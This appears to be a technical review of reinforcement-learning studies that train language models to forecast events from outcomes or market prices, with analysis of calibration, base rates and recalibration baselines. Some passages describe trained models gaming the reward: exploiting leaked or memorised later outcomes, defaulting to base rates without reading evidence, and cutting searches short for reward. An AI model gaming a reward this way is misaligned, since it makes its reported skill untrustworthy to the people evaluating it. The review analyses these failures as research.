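To remove luck from the reward, Singh and colleagues estimated from past games how often teams in the same situation had gone on to win, and rewarded the model for matching that rate. For example, if teams three points ahead with five minutes left had won 70% of the time, the target would be 70% whoever won the game being forecast.

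The reasoning was protected either by having the model answer without any or by applying a gradient mask, which leaves the reasoning tokens out of the update so that training reinforces only the final probability. With the mask, the model's forecasts still followed from the reasoning it wrote.

The version that answered directly was as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a leading general-purpose model without special training. However, its Brier score was no better than that model's or that of a simple statistical table. The market scored slightly better than all three, which Singh and colleagues attribute to information from the live game that the others lacked.

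A table could be expected to do as well, because the new reward is itself a base rate. It trains the model to predict how often teams in a given position win, and it penalizes any departure from that rate, even a justified one. Suppose the historical rate is 70%, but the starting quarterback has just been injured and the true probability is 50%. A forecast of 50% has a squared error of 0.04 against the historical rate, while a forecast of 70% has none. When the forecasts are scored against actual results, 50% has the better (lower) expected Brier score, at 0.25 compared with 0.29. The outcome reward is noisier, but on average it favours the forecast that accounts for the injury.

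The gradient mask has a similar drawback, because it stops the outcome from improving the reasoning as well as from damaging it. That may be reasonable for a task that can be done with a table, but many political questions depend on finding and weighing evidence, and the mask excludes both from training.

### Market prices as training labels

Few political events have thousands of close precedents, but many have a market price. Levy took the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading and gave Qwen models a short summary of news about each one, written by a search-based model. The reward measured how well the forecast matched the current price. The price is available immediately, so the questions did not need to have resolved.

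The score was the average of the logarithms of the forecast's probabilities for yes and no, weighted by the market's probabilities. Higher is better, and always answering 50% scores −0.69. During training, the average scores of Qwen models of three sizes rose from between −1.66 and −0.98 to between −0.42 and −0.31. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model that Levy did not train, scored −0.62.

The small models began worse than a constant 50% and ended well ahead of Claude. Part of that gain could come from learning the base rate. If the prices averaged 15%, for instance, a model that gave every question 15% would score −0.42. Levy uses Claude as the baseline, which doesn't rule this out.

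All three sizes of model ended at about the same level of performance, and Levy infers that the news summaries were limiting their performance. One question asked whether Israel or Iran would break their ceasefire by 11 July 2025. The summary wrongly treated missile fire on the day of the ceasefire as settling the question, and the model answered 100%, while the market stood at 0.6%. When Levy supplied longer summaries, Claude improved much more than the small trained models did.

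Levy had earlier tried rewarding outcomes on resolved questions from the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus. The models could look up old versions of Wikipedia articles, which excluded later information. The models consistently settled on answering 50% to every question. Levy thinks outcomes were too noisy for training at this scale.

The faulty division should push forecasts to the extremes, so it does not obviously explain this failure. It would have little effect only if the models could not tell the questions apart and about half the questions resolved yes, and then 50% would also be the best available answer. Outcome rewards do not always fail this way. Ye and colleagues improved a much larger model with an outcome reward on 1,028 Polymarket events.

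A market price also has faults as a label. Xu and colleagues list thin trading, herding and participants' errors. The price may still be a better label than the outcome, depending on how many similar events there are, which Lee and colleagues explore with a simulation.

Lee and colleagues use the example of a question from December 2023 about whether SpaceX would complete an orbital flight by June 2024. In their simplified version, a test in February either succeeds or fails, and the chance of a successful flight depends on the test result. A trainer could label the December question with the December price, the February price or the final outcome. Lee and colleagues simulated many similar events, averaged each kind of label and measured how far the average was from the true December probability.

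The December price was the best label when there were few events. It varies little from one event to the next, but averaging over more events does not remove mistakes that traders share. The outcome was the best label when there were many events, because its large errors cancel out on average.

If the true probability is 30%, the average of N independent outcomes has an expected squared error of 0.21/N. A price that is always five percentage points too high has a squared error of 0.0025, so their average becomes the better label after 84 similar events. This takes 21 events if the price is ten points too high, and 525 if it is two points too high.

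The February price can be the best of the three when traders misjudge the test. Suppose the flight has a 60% chance of success after a good test and a 10% chance after a bad one, and the test has a 40% chance of going well. The true December probability is then 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%. If traders think the test has a 60% chance of going well, the December price is 40%. By February they know the test result, so the price is 60% or 10%, and over many launches it averages the correct 30%. Its variance is 0.06, compared with 0.21 for the outcome. The average February price therefore becomes more accurate than the December price after six events, and the average outcome does so after 21.

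The simulation involves no language model, and its N is hard to apply to real training because nobody knows how many of the thousands of questions in a training set count as "similar" for a model learning about one election. Lee and colleagues recommend relying on prices where similar cases are rare and on outcomes where they are common.

They advise against training on prices alone, because a model that learns to reproduce the market will struggle to beat it. Lee and colleagues describe a compromise that Danny Halawi and colleagues used in 2024. If the price was 60% and the event happened, any forecast from 60% to 75% counted as correct. Another option is to reward the model based on the outcome but penalize forecasts that differ from the price, with a smaller penalty where few people trade.

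### Where real events differ

Bereket and Leskovec's simulation is the clearest evidence that an outcome reward can lead a model to the right probability, but it tests only the learning of base rates. The model was told each question's category and had about 500 outcomes per category to learn from. Because it had no evidence to weigh beyond the category, it could do no better than state the category's rate. The gene experiment used a model that reasons in words, but Bereket and Leskovec caution that the model's calibrated forecasts do not necessarily reflect rigorous reasoning.

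Levy's arithmetic task does require reasoning, but the problem contains everything needed to work out the exact probability. Careful people would therefore all get the same answer, unlike careful forecasters, who can reasonably disagree after reading the same news about a minister. A more informative version of the experiment would keep the coin flips and drop the faulty division. If the model's arithmetic then improved with enough problems, an outcome reward would have taught correct reasoning despite the noise.

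Coin flips are also independent, and nobody can look up their outcomes. A model in these simulations cannot succeed by basing forty forecasts on a guess about one election or by finding a leaked answer, so the simulations don't measure how strongly training on real questions would reinforce either strategy.

They also leave out rare exceptions, such as the minister whose party has abandoned her. A simulation could include them by giving a category of questions a 4% rate, except that one question in a hundred would carry a note that raises the probability to 40%. The experimenter would know both probabilities and could count how many outcomes a model needs before it starts using the note.

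## Training runs on resolved real-world questions

Models trained on the outcomes of real events usually forecast later events better than they did before training. They may have learned to reason better, but they may instead have picked up facts from the news in their prompts, learned how often questions resolve yes, stopped giving extreme probabilities, or found answers they shouldn't have had. The published training runs use different controls, each of which rules out only some of these causes.

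### A control with randomised outcomes

In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) trained two 14-billion-parameter models, Phi-4 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, on 9,427 Polymarket questions. Each model read news summaries and wrote two responses to each question with different forecasts. The researchers ranked the response whose forecast was closer to the outcome first, then applied Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other.

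The 2,300 test questions resolved between 25 December 2024 and 23 January 2025, at least ten days after the last training question. Training improved DeepSeek-R1's Brier score from 0.212 to 0.197 and Phi-4's from 0.221 to 0.200, close to the 0.196 of the much larger GPT-4o.

Turtel and colleagues also trained a control version of each model on the same rollouts with randomised rankings. DeepSeek-R1's control scored 0.212 and Phi-4's scored 0.214. The news in the prompts, practice with the format and the additional training therefore explain none of DeepSeek-R1's gain and about a third of Phi-4's. The rest depended on ranking the rollouts by the actual outcomes. Turtel and colleagues suspect that Phi-4 learned facts from the news, because its knowledge cutoff is much earlier.

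But a model can learn several things from outcomes, and the base rate is the easiest. Suppose 30% of the training questions resolve yes and the model always writes one forecast of 10% and one of 30%. When real outcomes decide the ranking, the lower forecast wins on 70% of the questions, so the model can learn to answer low without reading the news. The control, whose rankings are decided by coin flips, doesn't learn this because the lower forecast wins only half the time. The trained model would then beat the control even if it had learned only the base rate.

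A stricter control would shuffle the real outcomes among the questions. The lower forecast would still win 70% of the time, but its wins would be unrelated to the evidence. Turtel and colleagues describe their control both as randomised rankings and as randomised outcomes, and don't specify this kind of shuffle.

Ranking pairs of forecasts also encourages overconfidence because it leaves out the size of the errors. If the true probability in the example is 30%, the forecast of 30% has a better expected Brier score than the forecast of 10% (0.21 against 0.25), but it ranks below the 10% forecast seven times out of ten. The original GRPO similarly removes information about the size of the errors when it divides by the spread of the rewards.

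The results are consistent with bolder forecasting. The trained DeepSeek-R1 came within about 22 percentage points of the outcome on 33% of the questions, compared with 23% for the control. It also missed by more than 70 points slightly more often (8.5% compared with 7.6%). Bolder forecasts score better on questions where one outcome is much more likely, whether or not the reasoning behind them has improved.

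None of the later papers on these training runs reports a control with randomised outcomes.

### Overconfidence, gibberish and guard-rails

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel and colleagues trained the same small DeepSeek-R1 model by reinforcement learning, with the negative Brier score as the reward. They began with 10,000 Polymarket questions and later added 100,000 that a language model generated from news and other data. Their best results came from ReMax, a method that compares each reward with a learned prediction of it, and from GRPO without the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. The test set contained 1,265 Polymarket questions, all with forecast dates after the last training question resolved.

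| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without division, 110,000 questions | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, 110,000 questions, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Market price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about two fifths of the gap between the untrained model and the market. The score of 0.190 also benefits from combining seven forecasts per question, which can improve a score without learning. But ReMax had already reached 0.199 with 10,000 questions and without combining forecasts, so training accounts for at least 0.016 of the 0.025 improvement.

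Turtel and colleagues also simulated betting one share on every test question, against the market price. The ReMax model made $52 on $433 of stakes, and o1 made $39. Nearly all of the ReMax model's profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. This suggests that its forecasts contained information missing from the price. However, the untrained model also made a profit, and they report no comparison with a simple rule such as always betting on no.

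Some versions failed in ways that don't show up in the average scores. With the original GRPO and no safeguards, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. One question asked whether Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times in a press appearance with Macron that day. The model called this very unlikely and answered 0.000. In another trace, it reasoned that "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1". Neither trace justified certainty, although a high share of extreme forecasts isn't a fault in itself, since some events are nearly certain.

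Removing the division cut the share of extreme forecasts to 7.9%, but some of the model's text became garbled. In one trace, it switched between English and Chinese partway through a sentence about the quarterback Patrick Mahomes, and other traces contained fragments of words. An outcome reward doesn't prevent this as long as the rollout ends in a good probability.

For the larger training set, Turtel and colleagues therefore added an automatic scorer that deducted reward for stray foreign-language passages, gibberish and missing explanations. With these penalties, 13.1% of the forecasts were extreme, and gibberish was rarer but still occurred.

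The scorer could also add a small reward for the quality of the explanation, so the run with the guard-rails didn't test outcome reward alone. Turtel and colleagues don't report how much of the improvement came from this added reward.

### Learning the future

Turtel and colleagues trained on each question only once because repeated passes caused severe overfitting. A model that has memorised a question can repeat the rewarded answer without using the news. They describe this as learning "the future".

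But other groups have made several passes through their training questions and still improved on new ones. The ranked-pairs models kept improving until the fourth or fifth pass, and Chandak and colleagues made five passes. Memorising past outcomes doesn't directly affect forecasts of later events, but it wastes updates and can make the model overconfident. A test set that comes entirely after the training questions will show whether useful learning outweighs the memorising.

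Mantic's training and test periods overlapped in a run that Thinking Machines published. Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 questions dated from August 2024 to December 2025, then tested it on a Metaculus tournament from the second quarter of 2025.

The test questions were new to the model. But the research summary for a training question from autumn 2025 could mention how something had turned out in May, and a test question might ask about that outcome. Mantic doesn't mention removing such overlaps. Part of the rise from 38.6 to 45.8 points could therefore come from knowledge of later events picked up in training.

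The same doubt applies to another of Mantic's findings. The best combination of five forecasts from several models included two from the trained model, because its forecasts were accurate and differed from those of the leading commercial models. Mantic concludes that the model had learned its own way of forecasting, but knowledge of later events would also make its forecasts accurate and different.

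All the runs in this section were scored on questions that had already resolved. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of eleven analyses, notes that most claims that AI systems match the best human forecasters are based on tests of this kind, and that large live tests have not reliably reproduced those results. Mantic's successes in live tournaments in 2025 came from models without this training.

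### Other kinds of questions

Learning how often Polymarket questions resolve yes should not help a model on questions that have no yes or no answer. Chandak and colleagues ask questions of this kind, such as which country will face a new 25% US tariff by 30 July 2025. They trained OpenForecaster, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, on about 52,000 such questions generated from news articles, plus 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus. The model names one answer and states the probability that it is right.

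They adapted the Brier score to this format. A model that gives its answer a probability q scores 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. An honest forecaster's expected score is q². A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of only 0.01, barely more than the zero for answering "Unknown" with a probability of 0%.

When Chandak and colleagues trained on this score alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. They then added one point for every correct answer, which raises the expected reward of the 10% guess to 0.11, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The bonus doesn't depend on the stated probability, so the model still scores best when that probability matches its chance of being correct. Rewarding correct answers alone left the model so overconfident that it scored worse than if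 it had given every answer a probability of zero.

The final model answered 33% of 302 test questions correctly, more than a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model without this training. The test questions came from five news outlets that had supplied no training articles, so habits peculiar to the training outlets don't explain the result.

A smaller experiment compared training on open-ended questions with training on yes/no questions. The untrained model scored −0.009 on open-ended validation questions, where higher scores are better. Training on 20,000 open-ended questions raised this to 0.086, while training on 20,000 yes/no questions raised it only to 0.004. Training on open-ended questions alone did not improve forecasts on yes/no questions from Metaculus.

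If yes/no training had taught the model a general ability to weigh news, some of the benefit should have carried over. But the comparison is confounded because the yes/no questions came from Manifold and went back five years. The model may already have known many of the answers, in which case training would have rewarded it for remembering them.

Forecasting training improved OpenForecaster's calibration on three tests that involve no forecasting: SimpleQA, which covers obscure facts, and GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which contain science and exam questions. Knowing how often news events happen can't explain this improvement, but a general habit of claiming less certainty could, and one of the published examples shows such a habit developing. On the tariff question, where the correct answer was India, the untrained model named South Korea with 85% confidence. Its score improved as its confidence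 fell, first to 60% for South Korea partway through training and later to 30% for China, even though all three answers were wrong.

In another example, the model read the question more carefully after training. The question was who would give Harvard one week to produce records on its exchange visitors, and its background mentioned the Secretary of State. The untrained model chose Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, because the retrieved articles were about her. The trained model identified the mismatch between the articles and the background, and correctly named Marco Rubio. Because these examples were selected, they show that both kinds of change occurred but not which was more common.

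Chandak and colleagues also checked whether forecasts for related long-term questions were logically consistent. Their main text reports 44% and 19% fewer inconsistencies on two measures, but the table in their appendix gives 15% and 4%. The table also shows that the model got worse at making the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, with violations up by 46% on one measure and 37% on the other.

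Ye and colleagues applied the OpenForecaster recipe to a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, with mixed results. Its Brier score, on a scale from 0 to 2, improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on the FutureX benchmark but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on a set of Polymarket events. The answer format may explain part of the worse Polymarket result. The model gave only one answer and a probability, so Ye and colleagues had to divide the remaining probability evenly among the other answers, and there were often several.

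*Future-as-Label* tests a different kind of transfer, from generated questions to ones written by people. Turtel and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 5,120 generated questions, using the logarithmic score as the reward. The Brier score improved from 0.243 to 0.198 on 500 new generated questions and from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 human-written questions from Metaculus. Quirks of the question generator therefore can't explain the whole gain. Combining forecasts can't explain it either, since taking the median of seven forecasts from the model before this training improved the Metaculus score by only 0.008 and slightly worsened the score on generated questions.

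But the untrained model was hardly better than always forecasting 50%, so it was easy to improve on. If 27% or fewer of the generated questions resolved yes, always forecasting that share would have matched or beaten the trained model. For the Metaculus questions, the threshold is 23%. *Future-as-Label* doesn't report either share, so its results don't show how much the model learned beyond the base rate.

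Mantic's model already scored 38.6 points before training, well above the 22.3 points for always stating the previous tournament's base rate, so its gain is less likely to have come from learning that rate.

### Finding evidence and stating probabilities

An outcome reward can improve a forecast by improving the research or by improving the probability the model draws from it. The two may be connected in Mantic's run, where training raised the model's score by about 7 points when it had Mantic's research summaries and forecasting tools, but by only 3 when it had neither. Training didn't change the search agents, so the gain can't have come from better searching. The summaries are also the most likely way for news from after the test period to have reached the model, which may have added to the difference.

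Ye and colleagues designed a more direct test. Their trained model, AlphaBet, starts from GLM-4.5-Air and does its own searching during training. On 230 Polymarket events from March to May 2026, all later than the training events, its Brier score was 0.626, compared with 0.731 for the untrained model. The researchers then saved the articles each version had found and gave them to several models that could not search. AlphaBet's articles are more useful if the same model forecasts better with them, and AlphaBet is better at turning evidence into probabilities if it outperforms the untrained model on the same articles.

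| Reader | Untrained model's articles | AlphaBet's articles | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained GLM-4.5-Air | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| AlphaBet | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |

Every reader did better with AlphaBet's articles, including two models from other companies that had no part in the training. The improvement was small (0.011 to 0.016), but it is good evidence that an outcome reward can teach a model to find more useful material.

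AlphaBet with its own articles scored 0.074 better than the untrained reader with its own articles, and about four fifths of that gain came from changing the reader, which assigns the probabilities. When neither reader had any articles, AlphaBet was better by 0.035. The untrained model did worse there than if it had given every answer the same probability, which scores 0.771, while AlphaBet did about as well as that. This part of the gain looks more like a loss of unjustified confidence than new insight into events. With articles, AlphaBet's advantage grew to about 0.06, which Ye and colleagues take as a sign that it also gets more out of what it reads.

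A second control tested the effect of training AlphaBet on several forecast dates per event. A version trained on one date per event, with the same number of rollouts in each update, scored 0.668, worse than the 0.626 with several dates, so extra compute doesn't explain the benefit of using more dates. But the single-date version had only 1,028 different tasks, compared with 3,965, so it would have trained on each one more often. Some of its disadvantage may come from memorising outcomes.

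### Fewer searches

Afifi and colleagues also included search in the training. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model in a single pass over 2,113 Polymarket questions. Average search attempts per question fell from 3.8 to 2.25, and calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. Afifi and colleagues interpret this as discipline, because the trained model repeats fewer searches after empty or blocked results and reasons more from the evidence it has.

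Some of the fall is probably an improvement, because nothing is lost when the model stops attempting searches beyond its limit of three per question. The untrained model averaged 3.8 attempts, which suggests that it often continued after reaching the limit.

The reward also favored fewer searches for a reason unrelated to the evidence. Each search used one of the model's ten turns, and even a forecast of 50% earned 0.20 more than no forecast, which is far more than a typical improvement in accuracy. The model submitted a forecast on only 79% of the questions before training and almost every time afterward. A model that had learned only to stop early and answer would also search less and complete more forecasts.

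The better calibration also doesn't show that the research improved. In a separate run with searching switched off, training reduced the calibration error from 0.170 to 0.103, a slightly larger proportional fall than with searching on. Ye and colleagues observed fewer searches without a clear benefit. Their copy of OpenForecaster used its tools 8.3 times per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model, and they attribute its weaker results to having less evidence.

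The accuracy of Afifi and colleagues' model gives little support to the more favourable interpretation. The model had a Brier score of 0.254 on 265 test questions, which they present as ahead of every leading model they tested. Claude Opus 4.5 was next at 0.256, but a lead of 0.002 on that many questions is too small to mean anything. None of the models beat the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would have scored.

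A score above 0.25 also means that miscalibration raised the model's score by more than discrimination lowered it. The questions were hard, since Afifi and colleagues kept only those with a market price between 10% and 90% and withheld the price from the models. But useful forecasts were possible, since the market scored 0.189 and models given its price scored between 0.186 and 0.215. On the 104 questions priced between 30% and 70%, where Afifi and colleagues see the greatest benefit from training, the trained model scored 0.274 and the market 0.232.

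The question about a meeting between Trump and Iran shows why an outcome reward might discourage useful searches. After two searches, the trained model had found only old material and estimated 8%. Its third and last search found an April 2026 article reporting that the two countries were negotiating a nuclear agreement. The model raised its estimate to 75%, then lowered it to 20% and submitted that after noting that the talks were going through intermediaries and that Trump had to attend in person.

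The third search gave the model much better information about the situation but lowered its reward. Because no meeting took place, stopping after two searches and submitting 8% would have earned 0.99 instead of 0.96. If other rollouts on this question had stopped early, GRPO would have reinforced them over this one. Over many questions, the cases where a third search improves the forecast should outweigh cases like this, if the searches usually find something useful and the model interprets it well. Afifi and colleagues could test this by comparing the trained model's forecasts with and without the third search on the same questions.

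## Whether the gains are base rates, better calibration or more information

Training can improve a Brier score in three ways. The model may move all its forecasts towards the right average, adjust forecasts that are too extreme or not extreme enough, or get better at telling which events will happen. Researchers distinguish these effects by comparing the model with a constant forecast, fitting a statistical model to its errors, and recalibrating its forecasts.

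### A better score without reading an article

Suppose 20 of 100 questions resolve yes. An untrained model gives 10% to half of the questions and 50% to the rest, but its choices have nothing to do with what happens, so ten events happen in each half. It could improve in two steps:

| Forecasts | Average forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or 50%, unrelated to outcomes | 30% | 0.21 |
| 0% or 40%, unrelated to outcomes | 20% | 0.20 |
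| Always 20% | 20% | 0.16 |

When forecasts are unrelated to outcomes, the expected score is the sum of the uncertainty (0.16 here), the squared gap between the average forecast and the base rate, and the variance of the forecasts. For the untrained model, that is 0.16 + 0.01 + 0.04. Lowering every forecast by ten points removes the 0.01, and giving every question the same forecast removes the 0.04. An outcome reward favours both changes, and the model can make them without reading an article. Together they improve the score by 0.05, which is more than several of the gains in the previous section, although the final model still has no discrimination.

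Questions from prediction markets often have a low share of yes answers, partly because markets split a single event into many questions. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, collected 1,367 events containing 72,136 yes/no markets, or about 53 per event. When only one answer can be yes, as with the 100 cardinals, the rest must be no. Other groups of questions can have several yes answers, such as which people President Trump will officially meet in a given year.

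Some traders sum up the pattern as "nothing ever happens". Betting on no makes money only if market prices are too high, but forecasting no can produce a good Brier score even when they aren't. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, 83% of which resolved no. Always answering 17% would have scored 0.141, better than Claude Sonnet 4 (0.146) and Qwen3-32B (0.158).

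An experiment by Dai and colleagues shows how a pessimistic error can go unpunished on such questions. They trained a small model to correct other models' forecasts, using both outcomes and human crowd forecasts. They then repeated the training, first with every crowd forecast ten percentage points too high, then with every one ten points too low. The corrected forecasts for Claude scored 0.126 with accurate crowd forecasts, 0.137 with the high ones and 0.125 with the low ones.

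### Bias, information and noise

The bias-information-noise decomposition, which Satopää and colleagues introduced in 2021, estimates how much bias, information and noise each contribute to a difference in Brier score. Bias means that probabilities are too high or too low on average. Information is the variation in forecasts that correlates with outcomes, and noise is the variation that doesn't. The untrained model in the example has some bias, a lot of noise and no information.

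Real forecasts contain both information and noise. To separate them, the method assumes that hidden, normally distributed quantities underlie the outcomes and the forecasts, and estimates how closely those quantities vary together. Its estimates therefore depend on this assumption.

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel and colleagues used the decomposition to compare five proper scoring rules as rewards. They trained gpt-oss-120b separately with each one, keeping the questions, number of updates and other settings the same. The five were the logarithmic, Brier and spherical scores and two scores from the beta family. Beta(2,8) gives most weight to errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) to errors near 50%.

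Each model made five forecasts for each of 965 new questions. The last three columns of the table show how much each component improved, as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score. A negative number means the component got worse.

| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Less bias | Less noise | More information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.186 | 0.110 | – | – | – |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 6.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
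| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 5.8 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 6.4 | −0.4 | 2.2 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 6.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 3.7 | −1.6 | 3.7 |

The untrained model already had some discrimination, since 28.5% of the test questions resolved yes and always forecasting 28.5% would have given a Brier score of 0.204. Even so, lower bias accounts for 58% to 78% of the estimated net improvement, depending on the reward. The trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained model. Almost the same share of the training questions resolved yes (27.0%), so an average learned in training still fitted the test questions.

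The models trained on the logarithmic and Brier scores ended with nearly identical Brier scores, but according to the decomposition, the Brier reward added more information and the logarithmic reward removed more noise. A user who acts on single forecasts might therefore prefer the model trained on the logarithmic score. Averaging many forecasts cancels much of the noise, so a user who can do that might prefer the model trained on the Brier score.

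Turtel and colleagues repeated these two runs with three random seeds each. The difference in information and noise remained, but discrimination was equal, with an average AUC of 0.740 for both rewards. The AUC is how often a question that resolved yes gets a higher forecast than one that resolved no, so guessing gives 0.5. More information doesn't necessarily raise the AUC if the forecasts are also noisier, because noise puts questions in the wrong order.

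Noise can also be reduced without training. Taking the median of the untrained model's five forecasts improved its Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179, about a third of the gain from training on the Brier score.

The rewards also changed how much the models wrote, but longer reasoning was not associated with better forecasts. The model trained on the spherical score averaged 363 tokens per answer, while the one trained on Beta(8,8) averaged 2,692 and had the worst Brier score of the five.

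### Recalibrating the untrained model

Xu and colleagues warn that training may get credit for correcting a distortion that a much simpler calibrator could fix. A calibrator is a formula or small model that adjusts finished forecasts. Platt scaling, a common method, converts each probability to log-odds, multiplies the result by one number and adds another. Analysts choose the two numbers to fit questions that have already resolved. The multiplication makes forecasts more or less extreme, and the addition moves them all up or down.

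Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces each forecast with roughly the share of events that happened among forecasts at that level, without letting any forecast fall below one that started lower. Neither method uses the text of the question or changes the order of the forecasts, apart from creating ties. If an untrained model matches a trained one after such a correction, there is little evidence that training did more than improve the model's use of the probability scale.

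Dai and colleagues made this comparison with two models from the previous section, OpenForecaster and the 32-billion-parameter model from *Future-as-Label*. They fitted the calibrators on 1,917 questions that resolved between April and July 2025 and tested them on the later set in which 83% of questions resolved no.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison in biology. A model reads the results of published experiments and estimates the probability that another experiment supports a hypothesis, for example that a drug increases a gene's activity in a certain cancer cell line. Half of the hypotheses are supported. Igoe and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on a Brier reward, once with written reasoning and once without.

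The table compares each trained model with the model it started from, before and after recalibration. The first two rows use isotonic regression and the other two use Platt scaling.

| Trained model | Untrained | Trained | Untrained, recalibrated | Trained, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenForecaster | 0.185 | 0.157 | 0.141 | 0.139 |
| *Future-as-Label* | 0.158 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.134 |
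| Biology, with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.207 | 0.215 | 0.206 |
| Biology, without reasoning | 0.334 | 0.193 | 0.232 | 0.192 |

On the event questions, the recalibrated untrained models matched or beat the trained ones. Without recalibration, OpenForecaster scored worse than always answering 17%. When both models are recalibrated in the same way, OpenForecaster's lead over its starting model shrinks from 0.028 to 0.002, and the *Future-as-Label* model's lead shrinks from 0.021 to 0.003. Most of the improvement on this test therefore came from better calibration.

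The trained models discriminated slightly better than the untrained ones. Training raised OpenForecaster's AUC from 0.633 to 0.663 and the *Future-as-Label* model's from 0.661 to 0.677. But averaging ten forecasts from the untrained models raised the AUC to 0.661 and 0.700, respectively. Averaging takes more compute per question, but these results show that removing noise can improve discrimination about as much as the training did.

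The test may be unfair to the trained models in two ways. First, the calibrators learned from questions on the same platforms as the test, while the *Future-as-Label* model learned from generated questions. Second, both trained models had practised with news articles, but Dai and colleagues define a forecaster's input as the text of the question, such as its wording and resolution criteria. A test without articles can't measure any skill the models gained at reading them. Xu and colleagues recommend comparing training and calibration with the same data, model and amount of computing, which would remove the first problem.

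In the biology test, the models did have evidence to weigh. Without reasoning, the trained model kept a lead of 0.040 after recalibration, over a quarter of its original lead. With reasoning, its lead fell from 0.090 to 0.009. The training improved discrimination in both versions, but less in the one with reasoning. After recalibration, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no such training, scored the same as the trained model with reasoning.

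Igoe and colleagues also trained a version that outputs its probability as a number instead of writing it in words. After recalibration, this version scored 0.171, well ahead of Claude Opus 5's 0.200. Learning from outcomes can therefore teach a model to weigh evidence better, but the clearest gains here came from models that wrote no reasoning.

*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) uses recalibration as a baseline for measuring what a language model contributes. An outside forecast scored 0.0757 after Platt scaling on 4,974 questions, and combining it with a language model's forecast improved the score to 0.0732. The gain is small, but recalibrating the outside forecast alone did not produce it.

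### When the share of yes answers changes

A forecaster that relies on one overall base rate does badly when that rate changes. If the share of yes answers rises from 20% to 40%, always answering 20% scores 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

Dai and colleagues tested the same models and calibrators on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market. Untrained Qwen3-32B scored 0.238. Platt scaling worsened the score to 0.251, isotonic regression to 0.244, and *Future-as-Label* training to 0.258.

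A change in the base rate is a likely cause. After Platt scaling, the share of questions on which Qwen3-32B's forecast was on the right side of 50% fell from 83% in the main test to 60% on Kalshi. A model that always expected no would also have scored 83% in the main test, so the fall suggests that a much larger share of the Kalshi questions resolved yes. The topics also changed, from mostly politics in the main test to more than half finance on Kalshi.

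OpenForecaster, however, did better than its starting model on Kalshi, with a Brier score of 0.244 against 0.258 and an AUC of 0.632 against 0.609. Recalibrating the starting model with isotonic regression left its Brier score at 0.258, so training helped more than recalibration here. But a constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, only slightly worse than OpenForecaster.

Igoe and colleagues measured more directly what carries over to a new subject. They trained the version with a numerical output on two areas of biology and tested it on a third. It kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration that training on all three areas had produced, but almost none of the improvement in discrimination. The model had learned how high its probabilities should be, but not how to judge evidence in an unfamiliar area. Calibration was easier to transfer because all three areas had the same 50%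 base rate.

Recalibration also fails when it corrects the wrong error. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), Platt scaling with fixed parameters made every forecast more extreme, turning 70% into 81%, for example, and worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. One correction may not suit all the questions in a test. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a model that tends to be overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on questions from the economic database DBnomics, so its calibrator adjusts each source separately.

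### What base rates and calibration are worth

Better calibration is useful even when a model learns nothing new about individual events. Suppose a company moves its staff out of a region when the risk of fighting exceeds 30%. A model that ranks every region correctly but reports twice the true risk would lead the company to evacuate regions where the risk is only 16%. Recalibration could fix this, but it needs resolved questions of the same kind, and a company facing a new type of risk may not have any.

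Using base rates well also requires different rates for different kinds of questions. Suppose half of the 100 questions in the earlier example ask whether a minister will leave office, and 4% of those resolve yes. The other half ask whether a central bank will cut interest rates, and 36% resolve yes. A model that gives each question the rate for its kind scores 0.134, compared with 0.16 for always answering 20%. It distinguishes more likely events from less likely ones without reading any news. The bias-information-noise decomposition would count this as information.

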